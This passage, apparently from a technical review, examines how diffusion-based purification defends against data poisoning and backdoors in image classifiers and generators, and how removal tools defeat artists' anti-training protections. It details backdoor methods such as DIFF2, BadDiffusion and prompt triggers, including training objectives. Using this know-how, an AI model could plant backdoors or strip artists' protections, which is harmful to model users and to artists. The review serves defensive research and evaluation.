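*Attack success on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy in brackets. Narcissus is a clean-label backdoor with a faint trigger, and its figures are averages over ten target classes.*

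JPEG compression, which uses no generative model, does nearly as well here. These attacks are probably so easy to stop that they don't show which defence is better. Hong and colleagues consider it trivial to defend against poisons limited to 8 levels, the usual limit in PureGen's tests, so they doubled the limit in their own main tests.

PureGen's advantage is clearer on harder problems. On CINIC-10, a larger and more varied set of pictures, the Narcissus attack still had an average success rate of 18.9% after JPEG compression, and 92.1% for the worst class. PureGen's diffusion version reduced these rates to 4.8% and 7.7%, though clean accuracy fell from 86.3% to 79.4%.

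This cleaning fails against stronger poison. When the attacker poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, which is an entire class, and changed pixels by up to 16 levels, the Narcissus attack succeeded 69.4% of the time after diffusion cleaning and 77.5% after energy-based cleaning. Alternating between the two models several times lowered the success rate to 53.8%. With the same 10% poisoned but changes of up to 8 levels, attacks succeeded only 6.4% of the time after diffusion cleaning, but 52.5% after energy-based cleaning.

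The published version of PureGen reports robustness to poisons made with knowledge of the defence. Branch and colleagues tested no such poisons, although they write that attackers "cannot bypass" the standard lists. The step that chooses the nearest list has no usable gradient, but attackers can get around that with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

### When the label is wrong

Removing the trigger sticker from an image of a stop sign doesn't correct its "speed limit" label, so if 10% of a dataset is poisoned, even perfect purification of the images leaves up to 10% of the labels wrong.

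Struppek, Hentschel and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Diffusion-Based Image Variations for Robust Training on Poisoned Data*, try to correct for the wrong labels with a second classifier. They first train a "teacher" on the poisoned data, so it learns the backdoor. An image generator called Versatile Diffusion then makes a variation of every training picture based on its content. A "student" learns from these variations, half from the old labels and half from the teacher's predictions. If a variation no longer contains the sticker, the teacher's backdoor isn't triggered and the teacher predicts "stop", which counteracts the wrong label.

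The results depend on whether the generator really leaves the trigger out:

| Trigger and data | No defence | Variations only | Variations and teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard patch, Imagenette | 99.9% | 10.6% | 1.1% |
| White patch, 100 ImageNet classes | 95.9% | 62.9% | 0.4% |
| Yellow patch, Imagenette | 99.9% | 96.8% | 1.4% |
| Red patch, Imagenette | 99.9% | 98.9% | 24.1% |
| Blue patch, Imagenette | 99.9% | 98.6% | 97.5% |
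| Faint Hello Kitty picture, Imagenette | 85.4% | 4.1% | 18.8% |
| Faint Hello Kitty picture, 100 ImageNet classes | 80.0% | 1.9% | 84.3% |

*Attack success. The attacker poisoned 10% of Imagenette and 1% of the larger set.*

The teacher also improves clean accuracy. With the checkerboard trigger on Imagenette, clean accuracy was 80.3% without a defence, 66.3% with variations alone and 79.1% with variations and the teacher.

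With Hello Kitty, though, the teacher made things worse. Struppek and colleagues found pink areas and flowers in many of the variations. The teacher had learned to treat these as the trigger, so it probably passed the backdoor on to the student. The researchers expect the method to work better with less visible triggers but didn't test any. Each variation takes slightly less than a second to generate, so a million would take around eleven days if generated one at a time.

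*DATAELIXIR* (Zhou, Lv and colleagues, 2023) uses the wrong label as evidence of poisoning. It also starts by training a classifier on the poisoned data. This classifier labels the stickered stop sign "speed limit", but if purification removes the sticker, the label should change to "stop". A clean picture's label should stay the same throughout purification.

DataElixir adds noise to each picture and removes it five times in a row, using 150 steps each time, and keeps the last ten pictures from each round. The classifier labels all 50. If the second most common label appears at least five times, the original picture is suspicious. If nearly all the labels agree but differ from the label in the dataset, DataElixir treats the original picture as poisoned.

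Heavy noise can also change the label of a clean picture, so DataElixir looks for the attacker's target label. That label has an unusually large number of suspicious pictures, and their labels change to many different classes because the attacker took the pictures from many classes. DataElixir replaces only pictures with the target label. It picks a purified version that differs a lot from the original, to make sure the trigger is gone. The new label comes from the 50 votes or, for harder cases, from a new classifier trained on the pictures already cleaned.

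| Data | Poisoned pictures found | Clean pictures flagged | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.9% | 1.3% | 93.4% | 1.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 97.7% | 0.2% | 65.7% | 0.8% |

*Averages over eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and seven on Tiny ImageNet, with 10% of the data poisoned.*

After cleaning, 98.1% of the labels on CIFAR-10 were correct. Replacing the method of choosing pictures with a simpler rule raised attack success by 98 points, and replacing the relabelling method raised it by 63.

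The method is less suited to clean-label poison, because there is no wrong label to detect. Zhou and colleagues count a poisoned picture as found if its label changes, so the 92.8% detection rate for the one clean-label attack they tested would mean that DataElixir mostly replaced correct labels with wrong ones. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a newer clean-label attack that hides the trigger in the compressed representation from which an image generator draws extra training pictures. They report that it is highly robust to current defences.

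Zhou and colleagues tested one attacker who knows about DataElixir. This attacker assumed that purification leaves traces of the trigger in the training pictures, and ran the test pictures through the same process to reproduce those traces. The attack's success rate stayed below 5%. But the attacker used the standard triggers and didn't look for one that survives five rounds of purification.

### What the purifier learned from

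All of these methods need a generative model of clean pictures, ideally one trained on trusted pictures similar to those it will clean. The training pictures often don't need to come from the same dataset. With a diffusion model trained on ImageNet instead of CIFAR-10, DataElixir kept accuracy between 92.5% and 93.1% in five attacks, and none of them succeeded more than 0.8% of the time. A model trained only on faces still stopped the attacks but lowered accuracy to between 89.3% and 91.3%. Bhat and colleagues likewise found that training PureGen's generative models on dissimilar pictures hurt accuracy more than protection, especially in the diffusion version.

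PureGen's developers deliberately trained it on datasets other than the ones it cleaned. They describe training on CIFAR-10 as a "cheating" baseline, since the model has then seen clean copies of the poisoned pictures. Branch and colleagues trained PureVQ-GAN on the same poisoned CIFAR-10 set as the classifier and incorrectly write that this matches PureGen's procedure. PureVQ-GAN's higher accuracy in the table may partly come from training on the dataset it cleaned.

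A defender without any trusted pictures may have no choice but to train the purifier on poisoned ones. The experiments disagree about how dangerous this is:

| Purifier | Poison in the purifier's training data | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| PureVQ-GAN | Narcissus, in 1% of pictures | 1.6% |
| PureGen, diffusion | Narcissus in all classes, up to 16 levels | 2.9% |
| PureGen, energy-based | Narcissus in all classes, up to 16 levels | 17.7% |
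| DataElixir | BadNets patch | 99.8% |

*CIFAR-10. In every row, the attacker used the same kind of poison against the classifier.*

The kind of trigger probably explains much of the difference. A solid patch in a fixed position is easy for a generative model to learn and stays visible through the noise, so a model trained on many images with the patch will redraw it. The faint Narcissus pattern is harder to learn and more easily lost in the noise. DataElixir still found 85.5% of the poisoned pictures in that test, but this didn't help if the "purified" replacements contained the patch.

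The same poisoned diffusion model still cleaned datasets poisoned with four other triggers. After purification, those attacks succeeded only 0.7% to 1.5% of the time, and the purified pictures didn't give the classifiers a BadNets backdoor either. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest training the purifier on data from many untrusted sources, in the hope that its data and the classifier's won't share a trigger. That may be reasonable against an attacker who can poison only one source, but not against one who uploads the same stickered signs everywhere. It also doesn't help if someone has tampered with the purifier.

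### Comparing with a never-poisoned twin

Most of the accuracy losses above come from comparing a defended classifier with an undefended one, both trained on poisoned data. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, show that this comparison can mislead. They propose also training a twin model with the same network, settings and random seed but without the poison, and applying the same defence to it. The twin has no backdoor to remove, so any accuracy it loses comes from the defence itself. They call this loss the tare, after the weight of an empty container.

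Their tests cover defences that repair a finished model, not ones that purify data. With a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10, a repair method called SAU lowered the poisoned model's accuracy by 1.39 points and the twin's by 2.70. Plain fine-tuning lowered them by 1.01 and 0.13 points, respectively. The usual comparison can therefore greatly understate the harm a treatment does to a healthy model, or overstate it.

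Sometimes a defence seems to improve accuracy. Xu and colleagues traced one such case to a setting in BackdoorBench, a popular set of test programs. Training normally makes smaller adjustments to a model towards the end, but the setting prevents this for three attacks, including WaNet. The resulting models are undertrained, and any defence that involves more training makes up for it. Three such defences raised accuracy by 1.84 points on average in models trained the same way as the WaNet models but without poisoned images. With the setting corrected, the same defences lowered it by 0.78 points.

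DataElixir was tested on attacks from BackdoorBench, including WaNet. Zhou and colleagues report that it raised average accuracy above the poisoned model's by 0.26 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.91 points on Tiny ImageNet. Correcting wrong labels could well explain the gains, but so could undertrained models, and we can't tell which without a matched model for comparison.

A defender can easily measure how much purification itself lowers accuracy by training one classifier on unpoisoned pictures and another on purified copies of them. Struppek and colleagues did this and found that their method lowered clean accuracy on Imagenette from 82.75% to 81.07%. The loss was only 0.6 to 1.2 points when the training data was poisoned with the three black-and-white patch triggers, so testing only those poisoned models would have understated the accuracy lost to purification.

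A twin also helps judge attack success, because a model without a backdoor sometimes gives the attacker's label by mistake. In one of Hong and colleagues' experiments, the heaviest noise left classifiers with about 27% accuracy, and the measured attack success rate was 6% to 12%, compared with about 10% for random guessing among ten classes. Good classifiers make some of these mistakes too. The twins that Xu and colleagues accepted as clean on CIFAR-10 had attack success rates between 0.6% and 4.5%, so the Narcissus figures of 1.4% to 1.8% for PureGen, PureVQ-GAN and JPEG may include no successful attacks.

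## Cleaning images that were altered to prevent AI training

Sometimes the person who poisons the data is an artist or photographer who doesn't want anyone to train on it, and the person who purifies it wants to train on it anyway. The techniques are much the same as in the previous section, but here successful purification removes the owner's protection against training.

### Two ways to spoil a picture for training

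Unlearnable examples are correctly labelled pictures with faint changes that stop a classifier from learning anything useful from them. One of the simplest kinds adds the same random pattern to every picture in a class. The classifier learns the pattern because it is easier to learn than what the objects look like, and then fails on pictures without it. *BridgePure* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine such protections, which cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.0% to between 9.5% and 23.8%. However, the owner has to alter nearly all the data. Adding 4,000 unaltered pictures to 40,000 protected ones brought accuracy back to 80.3% on average.

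Other tools target image generators, which a forger can fine-tune on a few works by one artist to produce new pictures in that artist's style. *Glaze* (2023) describes a tool that makes small changes to artworks so that a generator trained on them learns the wrong style. For example, a charcoal portrait might look unchanged to people but resemble a Jackson Pollock painting to the model. The tool offers little protection for styles that generators can already imitate well, such as impressionism.

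*Nightshade* (2023) describes a more aggressive tool, which alters pictures so that a generator trained on them draws the wrong thing for particular prompts. MediaNama (2024) reported that the tool's developers told artists they wanted to make unlicensed training data more expensive to use, not to break models. People have downloaded the two tools almost nine million times, according to the University of Cambridge (2025).

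### ECLIPSE and unlearnable pictures

*ECLIPSE* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a defense for a trainer who has scraped pictures from the web and can't tell whether someone has made them unlearnable. The trainer also has a few clean pictures (2,000 for CIFAR-10) and trains a diffusion model on them. ECLIPSE adds noise to the scraped pictures and uses this model to remove it, as DiffPure does, then turns some pictures grey and adds a little more noise.

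| Poison | No cleaning | Diffusion step alone | JPEG compression alone | ECLIPSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM (smooth) | 17.6% | 27.5% | 78.4% | 82.8% |
| REM (smooth) | 27.3% | 35.7% | 81.5% | 82.7% |
| LSP (smooth) | 24.5% | 39.9% | 79.6% | 84.6% |
| EFP (smooth) | 86.6% | 75.9% | 70.5% | 77.2% |
| SEP (fine) | 9.0% | 45.0% | 80.9% | 82.9% |
| TAP (fine) | 26.2% | 86.6% | 80.8% | 86.1% |
| URP (fine) | 16.8% | 86.9% | 81.3% | 87.0% |
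| AR (fine) | 10.6% | 84.0% | 81.4% | 87.3% |
| Average | 27.3% | 60.2% | 79.3% | 83.8% |
| No poison | 95.0% | – | 85.2% | 90.4% |

*Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test pictures. "Smooth" poisons change whole areas of a picture, and "fine" ones change small details.*

ECLIPSE recovers most of the lost accuracy, but only part of that recovery comes from the diffusion model. Greying the images and adding light noise, without diffusion, averaged 70.5% accuracy, better than the diffusion step alone. JPEG compression came within 5 points of the full method, though it lowers accuracy more when the data are clean. One of the eight poisons, EFP, barely reduced accuracy, and ECLIPSE lowered it by a further 9 points.

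The weak diffusion results on smooth poisons also call for some caution. ECLIPSE's paper reports exactly the same figures for AVATAR, a rival diffusion purifier, as for its own diffusion step on all eight poisons. Wang, Lu and colleagues tested AVATAR with a diffusion model trained on 50,000 clean pictures and measured 88% to 90% on EM, REM and LSP. ECLIPSE's small clean set may explain much of the difference. However, a trainer who already has 50,000 clean pictures has little need for the protected ones.

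Wang, Hu and colleagues also used their knowledge of ECLIPSE to design a poison against it, and accuracy after cleaning was still 82.6%. But they optimised this poison against a classifier built from the diffusion model's network, not through the denoising process. The history of DiffPure suggests that a more direct attack could reduce accuracy further. They acknowledge that ECLIPSE works less well against poisons with no limit on how much they change an image.

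### BridgePure and leaked pairs

Protection tools are public, so anyone with a few unprotected pictures, such as old posts from before the tool existed or photographs of paintings in a gallery, can run them through the tool to get pairs of original and protected pictures. BridgePure trains a diffusion model on these pairs to turn protected pictures back into their originals, whereas an ordinary purifier only models what natural pictures look like.

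| Pictures | Never protected | Protected | After BridgePure, 500 pairs | After BridgePure, 4,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, nine protections | 94.0% | 9.5–23.8% | 84.3–94.1% | 92.9–93.9% |
| CIFAR-100, nine protections | 74.3% | 1.5–36.1% | 62.8–74.2% | 71.0–74.6% |
| 100 ImageNet classes, three protections | 66.2% | 6.8–26.8% | 62.8–65.9% | 64.3–66.3% |
| Faces of 100 people, three protections | 87.8% | 1.7–3.2% | 82.5–87.8% | 87.5–87.6% |

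*Accuracy of classifiers trained on each version.*

BridgePure needed only 100 pairs to reach 93% accuracy against one protection on CIFAR-10. With 500 pairs, it reached an average of 91.9%, while adding 500 unprotected CIFAR-10 pictures to the training data raised average accuracy to only 49.3%. Leaked pairs aren't always necessary, though. DiffPure, which uses none, restored accuracy on the faces to between 78.0% and 86.5%.

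For art, Wang, Lu and colleagues used Mist or version 2.1 of Glaze to protect 20 paintings by Stas Voloshin, with his permission. Five or ten pairs from his other paintings were enough to keep visible marks of the protection out of the forged pictures. They tested only one artist and showed example pictures, without ratings by outsiders.

A BridgePure model trained on one set of photographs often cleaned another set poorly. After training on CIFAR-100 pairs, it raised CIFAR-10 accuracy above 90% for only two of nine protections. It transferred much better between sets of paintings, and a model trained on Monet's work also cleaned Voloshin's. An attacker may therefore be able to clean an artist's protected pictures even if the artist has never posted an unprotected one.

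Wang, Lu and colleagues suggest that protection services verify who owns a picture and avoid offline apps, which let anyone create pairs of unprotected and protected images without being observed. Glaze's developers built their app to work offline so that no art reaches their servers. Following the suggestion would require artists to upload their unprotected work to a protection service.

### Asking people to judge the forgeries

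An earlier purifier, IMPRESS, was reported to work against Glaze. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023), the Glaze team objected that IMPRESS had little effect for artists who weren't already famous, that its metrics were flawed, and that it also degraded mimicry of unprotected art.

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, designed their study to meet the first two objections. They protected works by five historical and five contemporary artists with Glaze, Mist or Anti-DreamBooth, then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, on 18 pictures per artist. Human raters compared each forgery with one from a model trained on the unprotected originals, judging quality and style. If protection made no difference, raters should prefer the forgery from protected art 50% of the time.

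The best method regenerated the protected pictures with an ordinary upscaling model. Its median score was above 40% for all three tools. It did about equally well on historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%), so the objection about fame didn't hold for this method. Even when nobody tried to remove Glaze, forgeries from glazed art scored 30%, although Glaze's original evaluation implied at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues attribute this to small differences in the fine-tuning software, which an artist can't control.

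The study's claim that forgers can "easily" bypass all these protections is mostly fair, but 40% falls short of the 50% that would mean raters chose forgeries made from protected and unprotected art equally often. The results reach or pass 50% when the forger tries four methods and keeps whichever result the raters liked best, while the comparison model gets one try. A real forger can do this, but extra tries would also help with unprotected art. The raters were online workers because most artists the researchers approached were reluctant to join a study that exposed weaknesses in these tools.

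Glaze's developers confirmed that the method had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0, and they released version 2.1 in response. They argued that the method also removes details of the artist's style, especially in textured work and faces. When Hönig and colleagues shared their code, the developers acknowledged that it produced better pictures than their own attempt to reproduce the attack. The update may have helped, since Wang, Lu and colleagues later found that upscaling left visible patterns in paintings protected with version 2.1, although BridgePure left none.

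### Newer removers and sturdier protection

Some tools recover the protective pattern and subtract it. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to do this using examples from the public protection tools. The model detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures with no false alarms. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) takes this success as a sign that existing protections use a narrow, regular set of patterns, and explores less regular patterns.

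Detection may give some artists what they wanted, because a company that discards every picture LightShed flags won't train on those pictures.

*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose image editors on six kinds of protection. One was SIREN, published in 2025, which marks pictures so their owner can later show that someone trained a generator on them. Editing cut the share of generated pictures that the owner could trace from 100% to 1.6%.

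The results for Mist are less clear. In a small study with 15 raters, pictures made from Mist-protected photographs did not differ significantly from those made from unprotected ones, so a purifier had little damage to repair. The raters gave lower ratings to pictures made after LightShed's treatment, which suggests that removal tools can fail or make the results worse.

Pleimling and colleagues then tried to build protections that take the editor into account, using SIREN and UnGANable, which protects photographs of faces from deepfakes. They report that both attempts failed. For UnGANable, only about three of the 17 test pictures (17%) stayed protected.

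### Who moves last

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) explain in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* why a photograph's owner is at a disadvantage. The owner alters the photograph once, before posting it, and the change has to fool every future model. Someone who has collected the photographs can wait for better models instead of attacking the protection. Updating the tool protects new uploads but not the copies that others already have.

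The order is usually reversed when a purifier protects a deployed model from adversarial examples. The defender installs the purifier first, and the attacker can study it before choosing an input, as happened with DiffPure. This purifier must also work against later attacks, whereas a forger needs only one purifier that works on pictures already saved.

However, moving last is useful mainly to someone who can tell whether the move worked. A forger can see that a picture has the wrong style, and a trainer with unlearnable data can see that accuracy is terrible. The Narcissus attackers in the previous section finalized their poison before PureGen cleaned it, and the strongest version still usually succeeded. The trainer could in principle switch to another purifier, but wouldn't know to, because ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor.

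The UnGANable experiment is an exception in the other direction, because the protector adapted to a known remover and still mostly failed. The attempt was fairly weak, though. Pleimling and colleagues ran the editor after each adjustment of the protection, but they don't describe computing gradients through it, the method that finally revealed DiffPure's weakness. A stronger attempt might produce changes that survive one particular purifier, but the forger could then choose a different one.

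### What partial protection is worth

On their website, Glaze's developers call the tool "not a permanent solution" and present it as a way to protect artists until laws and regulations catch up. They compare it to antivirus software and spam filters, which are useful even though people keep finding ways around them. They say that artists are losing work now, and that artists understand they will have to update their tools and protect their pictures again. Ben Zhao, one of the developers, said on a University of Chicago podcast that Nightshade was meant to give "a little bit of teeth to copyright".

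Hönig and colleagues reply that a tool wrongly believed to be safe can leave artists worse off, because they may publish work they would otherwise have kept back. The protection also visibly degrades the art, and artists can't check how well it works for their own style. The Glaze website gives some support to the worry about false safety, since it says that resizing a picture or adding noise doesn't break Glaze, and only further down mentions an attack that combined noise with upscaling and had "significant results" against version 1.1.

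Both sides could be right about different artists. For someone who has to post a portfolio to find work, even modest protection may be worth the trouble. In Hönig and colleagues' study, Glaze lowered raters' preference for a forger's images by about 20 points when the forger did nothing to counter it, and by about 10 when the forger used upscaling. Relying on that protection is riskier for someone who would otherwise have kept the pictures offline.

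Whether Nightshade achieves its economic aim depends on how many pictures need cleaning. BridgePure took 138 seconds to clean 64 small pictures on one graphics processor, or about 2.2 seconds each. At that speed, a forger can clean 20 pictures in under a minute, while a billion would take about 68 years on one processor, or 25 days on a thousand. A large company could probably afford this, though the cost would be significant, and a reliable detector would reduce it by picking out the pictures that need cleaning.

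## When the image generator itself carries the backdoor

Most users download the generative model that their purifier relies on, because training one is expensive. If someone has tampered with that model, the purifier can let attacks through. A backdoored generator is also a problem for people who only want to make pictures with it. In that case, regeneration has to protect them from the generator itself.

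### A sabotaged purifier

*Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack called DIFF2. A sabotaged diffusion model cleans ordinary pictures and adversarial examples as before, but lets through pictures with the attacker's trigger, which then fool the classifier. The attacker doesn't tamper with the classifier or need to know exactly which one the victim uses.

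First, the attacker computes a pattern r that makes a stand-in classifier give the wrong label when mixed faintly into almost any picture x:

triggered picture = (1 − w) · x + w · r

A weight w of about 0.06 gave the best balance between strength and visibility. It changes each colour value by at most about 15 of 255 levels. The attacker then trains the diffusion model further, on clean and triggered pictures together, to minimise

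(error in restoring x) + λ · (error in restoring the triggered picture)

The first term keeps the purifier working normally. The second trains it to treat the pattern as part of natural pictures. In the earlier formula for what an ideal denoiser returns, this raises p(z), the probability of z as a natural picture, for pictures that contain the pattern. A clean purifier removes the pattern like any other adversarial change, but the backdoored one restores it.

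| Purifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a standard attack | Triggered pictures misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 91.8% | 86.5% | 7.9% |
| Sabotaged, faint pattern | 91.4% | 85.7% | 82.3% |
| Sabotaged, 5 × 5 patch | 70.5% | 60.3% | 85.2% |

*CIFAR-10, with a score-based (SDE) diffusion model, the kind used in DiffPure. The attacker accepts any wrong label.*

The unsabotaged purifier's 7.9% rate is no higher than the classifier's ordinary error rate of 8.2%, so the pattern has essentially no effect until someone sabotages the purifier. Someone who tested the sabotaged model before using it would see accuracy fall by 0.4 points on clean inputs and 0.8 points under attack. The test under attack is probably weak, since corrected attacks reduce the accuracy of such purifiers to below 50%, but a careful user might well run it.

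A visible patch, like the sticker on the stop sign, also works as a trigger but is much easier to notice in testing. When the trigger is the faint pattern, the purifier only has to leave the picture alone, but a patch requires it to turn the picture into a different one that fools the classifier. Learning to do this makes the purifier handle clean pictures worse.

The faint pattern works less well when the victim's classifier differs a lot from the attacker's stand-in. Against a vision transformer, it succeeded 42.5% of the time. On larger ImageNet images, with a different diffusion model and a classifier similar to the stand-in, it succeeded 74.2% of the time.

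A purifier that is clean when downloaded can still acquire a backdoor, because users often fine-tune it on pictures from the web. Li, Pang and colleagues added pictures containing the trigger to the fine-tuning data and changed nothing else. The attack succeeded 41.5% of the time with 0.3% of the data poisoned, 74.9% with 1%, and 79.1% with 2%. Clean accuracy stayed at about 89%. PureGen's diffusion model withstood training on the faint Narcissus pattern, but the DIFF2 result suggests that a defender can't assume faint patterns are too hard to learn.

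DIFF2 also weakens certified defences that classify many noisy copies of a picture. The share of triggered pictures with a correct label guaranteed within a radius of 0.5 fell from 59.8% to 8.7%. The reported share for a radius of 1.0 was higher, at 17.4%. A guarantee for the larger radius includes the smaller one, so either the two figures come from different settings or one of them is wrong.

### Defending against a sabotaged purifier

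Li, Pang and colleagues tried several countermeasures:

- Moving the purified picture back to within 8 levels of the input left attack success at 85.6%. It also cut accuracy on ordinary adversarial examples to 33.4%, because it restored much of what the purifier had removed.
- Adversarial training of the classifier reduced the misclassification of triggered pictures to 22.2%, when about 20% of clean pictures were misclassified anyway. An attacker who prepared for this with a stronger pattern raised the figure to 49.5%.
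- A check for sabotage turns clean pictures into almost pure noise, has the diffusion model rebuild them and looks at the classifier's labels. A sabotaged model tends to draw triggered pictures, so too many get the same label. In a test with 10 honest and 10 sabotaged models, this worked well when the attacker wanted one particular label. When any wrong label would do, the results for the two groups overlapped.

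Another option is to run two purifiers from unrelated sources, one after the other. The untampered purifier in the table stopped the faint pattern almost completely, so it may be enough for one of the two to be untampered. The second pass would reduce clean accuracy somewhat and take more computing time, and it wouldn't help if both models came from the same tampered original.

Li, Pang and colleagues note that more than 100 malicious models have been found on Hugging Face, a public repository. This shows that attackers upload models there, though not that any of these models were sabotaged purifiers. A user who downloads a purifier should therefore care more about who trained it, and whether the file is still the one they released, than about its accuracy. The same applies to the data used for fine-tuning.

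### Triggers in the starting noise

When a diffusion model makes a picture from scratch, its input is random noise. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) presents BadDiffusion, an attack that puts the trigger in that noise. In one example, a model that normally generates faces draws a particular cat whenever the noise contains a faint pair of glasses.

The attacker changes the noising process used in training. For poisoned examples, the noisy picture at each stage is

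x(t) = √α · target + (1 − √α) · r + √(1 − α) · ε

where r is a picture containing the trigger, ε is random noise and α falls from 1 to almost 0, as in DiffPure. At the start, x(t) is the attacker's target picture, and at the end it is the trigger picture covered in noise. The model learns to run this backwards, from trigger to target, while it learns the normal process from the clean examples.

Poisoning 5% of the data was enough for most triggers on CIFAR-10, and 20% was enough for the face images. The attacker can fine-tune a published model, sometimes with only ten passes through the data. Chou and colleagues found that the backdoored models often produced better clean images than the original model. The extra training may explain this, since they did not compare against a model fine-tuned on clean data for just as long.

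For ordinary image generation, the defender can discard the starting noise and draw new noise. Unlike a photograph or a prompt, the noise contains nothing the user needs to keep, so the defender can replace all of it, which removes any trigger. This includes the trigger in *TooBad* (2026), which covers the whole image and which an algorithm optimises to be hard to see. Adding noise instead of replacing it is much less effective, since mixing in an equal amount of fresh noise and rescaling the result would weaken the trigger by only about 30%.

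The defender cannot replace the input when the user supplies a picture, for example to have a damaged part filled in. The BadDiffusion attack also works on this task, so the defender has to purify the picture while preserving its content.

Chou and colleagues discovered another defence by accident. At each step, the sampler estimates the finished picture and clips any colour values outside the normal range. This stopped the backdoored models from generating the target and hardly affected clean pictures, but Chou and colleagues warn that it may not withstand an attacker who plans for it.

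### Triggers in the prompt

Most people now use text-to-image generators, where the trigger can be in the prompt. The attacks differ in which part of the generator they change. Rickrolling changes the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers. Its trigger is a letter from another alphabet that looks like an "o". VillanDiffusion fine-tunes the denoising network, and EvilEdit directly edits the weights that connect this network to the text. A fourth attack uses Textual Inversion, a technique for teaching a generator new concepts, to make the generator draw a Chow Chow dog when the prompt contains "beautiful car".

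Regenerating the image from new starting noise doesn't help because the trigger is still in the prompt. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports an average attack success rate of 99.82% across different random starts on Stable Diffusion XL. The survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) cites an analysis in which the link between prompt and target persisted when researchers added random noise.

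The defender can change the prompt instead. In *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024) first replace lookalike letters with normal ones. They then swap some words for synonyms or translations, so that "white cat" might become "white gato", and delete, swap or insert a few letters at random. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, this reduced the success rate of two Rickrolling triggers and two Textual Inversion triggers from 100% to zero. For two VillanDiffusion triggers, the rate fell from 99% to 28% and from 100% to 30%.

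The Rickrolling result doesn't require a generative model, since a simple table of lookalike letters removes the trigger every time. The misspelled prompt "Beautful car" also produced a normal car, because the backdoor was tied to the correctly spelled phrase.

The same researchers got much worse results a year later, when Chew, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *PEPPER*, tested these ideas on EvilEdit with the trigger "mb pen":

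| Change to the prompt | Attack success, judged by CLIP | Attack success, judged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Replace every word that has a synonym | 100% | 100% |
| Ask a language model to paraphrase | 100% | 99% |
| The 2024 method | 63% | 32% |
| PEPPER | 1% | 0% |

Paraphrasing failed because the attack affects similar phrases as well as the exact trigger. In another example, the trigger "beautiful cat" makes the generator draw a zebra, and so does "pretty neko". The 2024 method did better partly because its spelling changes moved the prompt further from the trigger, but those changes could also turn "pen" into "pan" or "cat" into "car".

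PEPPER uses a language model to replace wording in the prompt with a phrase that means something different but looks the same in a picture, such as "beige beverage" for "latte coffee". This idea comes from a technique for getting around content filters, in which someone asks for watermelon juice to get a picture of blood. PEPPER also makes the prompt longer, so that more words besides the trigger influence the picture.

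| Attack and trigger | Short prompt, before → after PEPPER | Long prompt, before → after PEPPER |
|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, lookalike "o" | 100% → 0% | 50% → 0% |
| Textual Inversion, "beautiful car" | 100% → 0% | 30% → 0% |
| EvilEdit, "mb pen" | 100% → 1% | 0% → 1% |
| EvilEdit, "beautiful cat" | 100% → 32% | 2% → 3% |
| VillanDiffusion, "[V]" | 100% → 10% | 50% → 17% |
| VillanDiffusion, "latte coffee" | 97% → 100% | 100% → 81% |

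*Attack success on Stable Diffusion, judged by CLIP. Short prompts have the form "a photo of" plus the trigger. Long ones are ordinary picture captions with the trigger added.*

The low EvilEdit figures for long prompts are not evidence that PEPPER works, because the attack hardly worked on those prompts even without the defense. The short prompts do test PEPPER, and it succeeds on most of them. It fails on "latte coffee", the phrase Chew and colleagues use to illustrate the method. VillanDiffusion affects a wide range of related phrases, and a rewrite such as "creamy caramel-colored steamed milk beverage" may be one of them.

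PEPPER also changes what the user gets. It rewrote "A photo of beautiful car" as a long description of a "metallic chariot" parked on a city street, and it turned "a photo of sks", where "sks" was a nonsense trigger, into a request for a collection of rifles. The added street may not bother someone who wanted a plain picture of a car, but such changes are a problem for anyone who needs exactly what they typed.

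Combining PEPPER with UFID, a detector that looks for suspiciously similar pictures, gave better results. Chew and colleagues report zero attack success on all short prompts. That is true with GPT-4o as the judge, but the attack success rate measured with CLIP was still 30% for "beautiful cat" and 12% for "[V]". UFID works by rejecting prompts, so in some of the cases where the defense succeeds, the user gets no picture.

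### A trigger that keeps its meaning

*Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, where the trigger is the meaning of the prompt, also reports how often that trigger survives rewording. The attacker planted the backdoor using 11 descriptions of one scene, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden. GPT-5 then wrote 100 new descriptions of the same scene, and all of them triggered the backdoor. A version with emoji in place of some words also triggered the backdoor.

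The backdoor depends on the prompt describing the whole scene. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, leaving out the garden lowered attack success to 17.8%, and leaving out the butterfly lowered it to 3.0%. A defender could therefore disable the trigger by dropping part of the prompt, but the image would then lack something the user asked for, such as the butterfly.

PEPPER might do better than an ordinary paraphrase because it is designed to move away from the original meaning, but it would have to move quite far. The new descriptions' similarity to the original prompts ranged from 0.65 to 0.94, where 1 means identical meaning, and the attack worked across that whole range.

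Detectors did badly too, partly because the attacker's target picture contains several objects. UFID flagged 20.1% of triggered prompts, compared with 18.7% of prompts given to a model without a backdoor. When the target contained only one object, two versions of another detector, T2IShield, caught 98% and 100% of triggered prompts.

### Cleaning the finished picture

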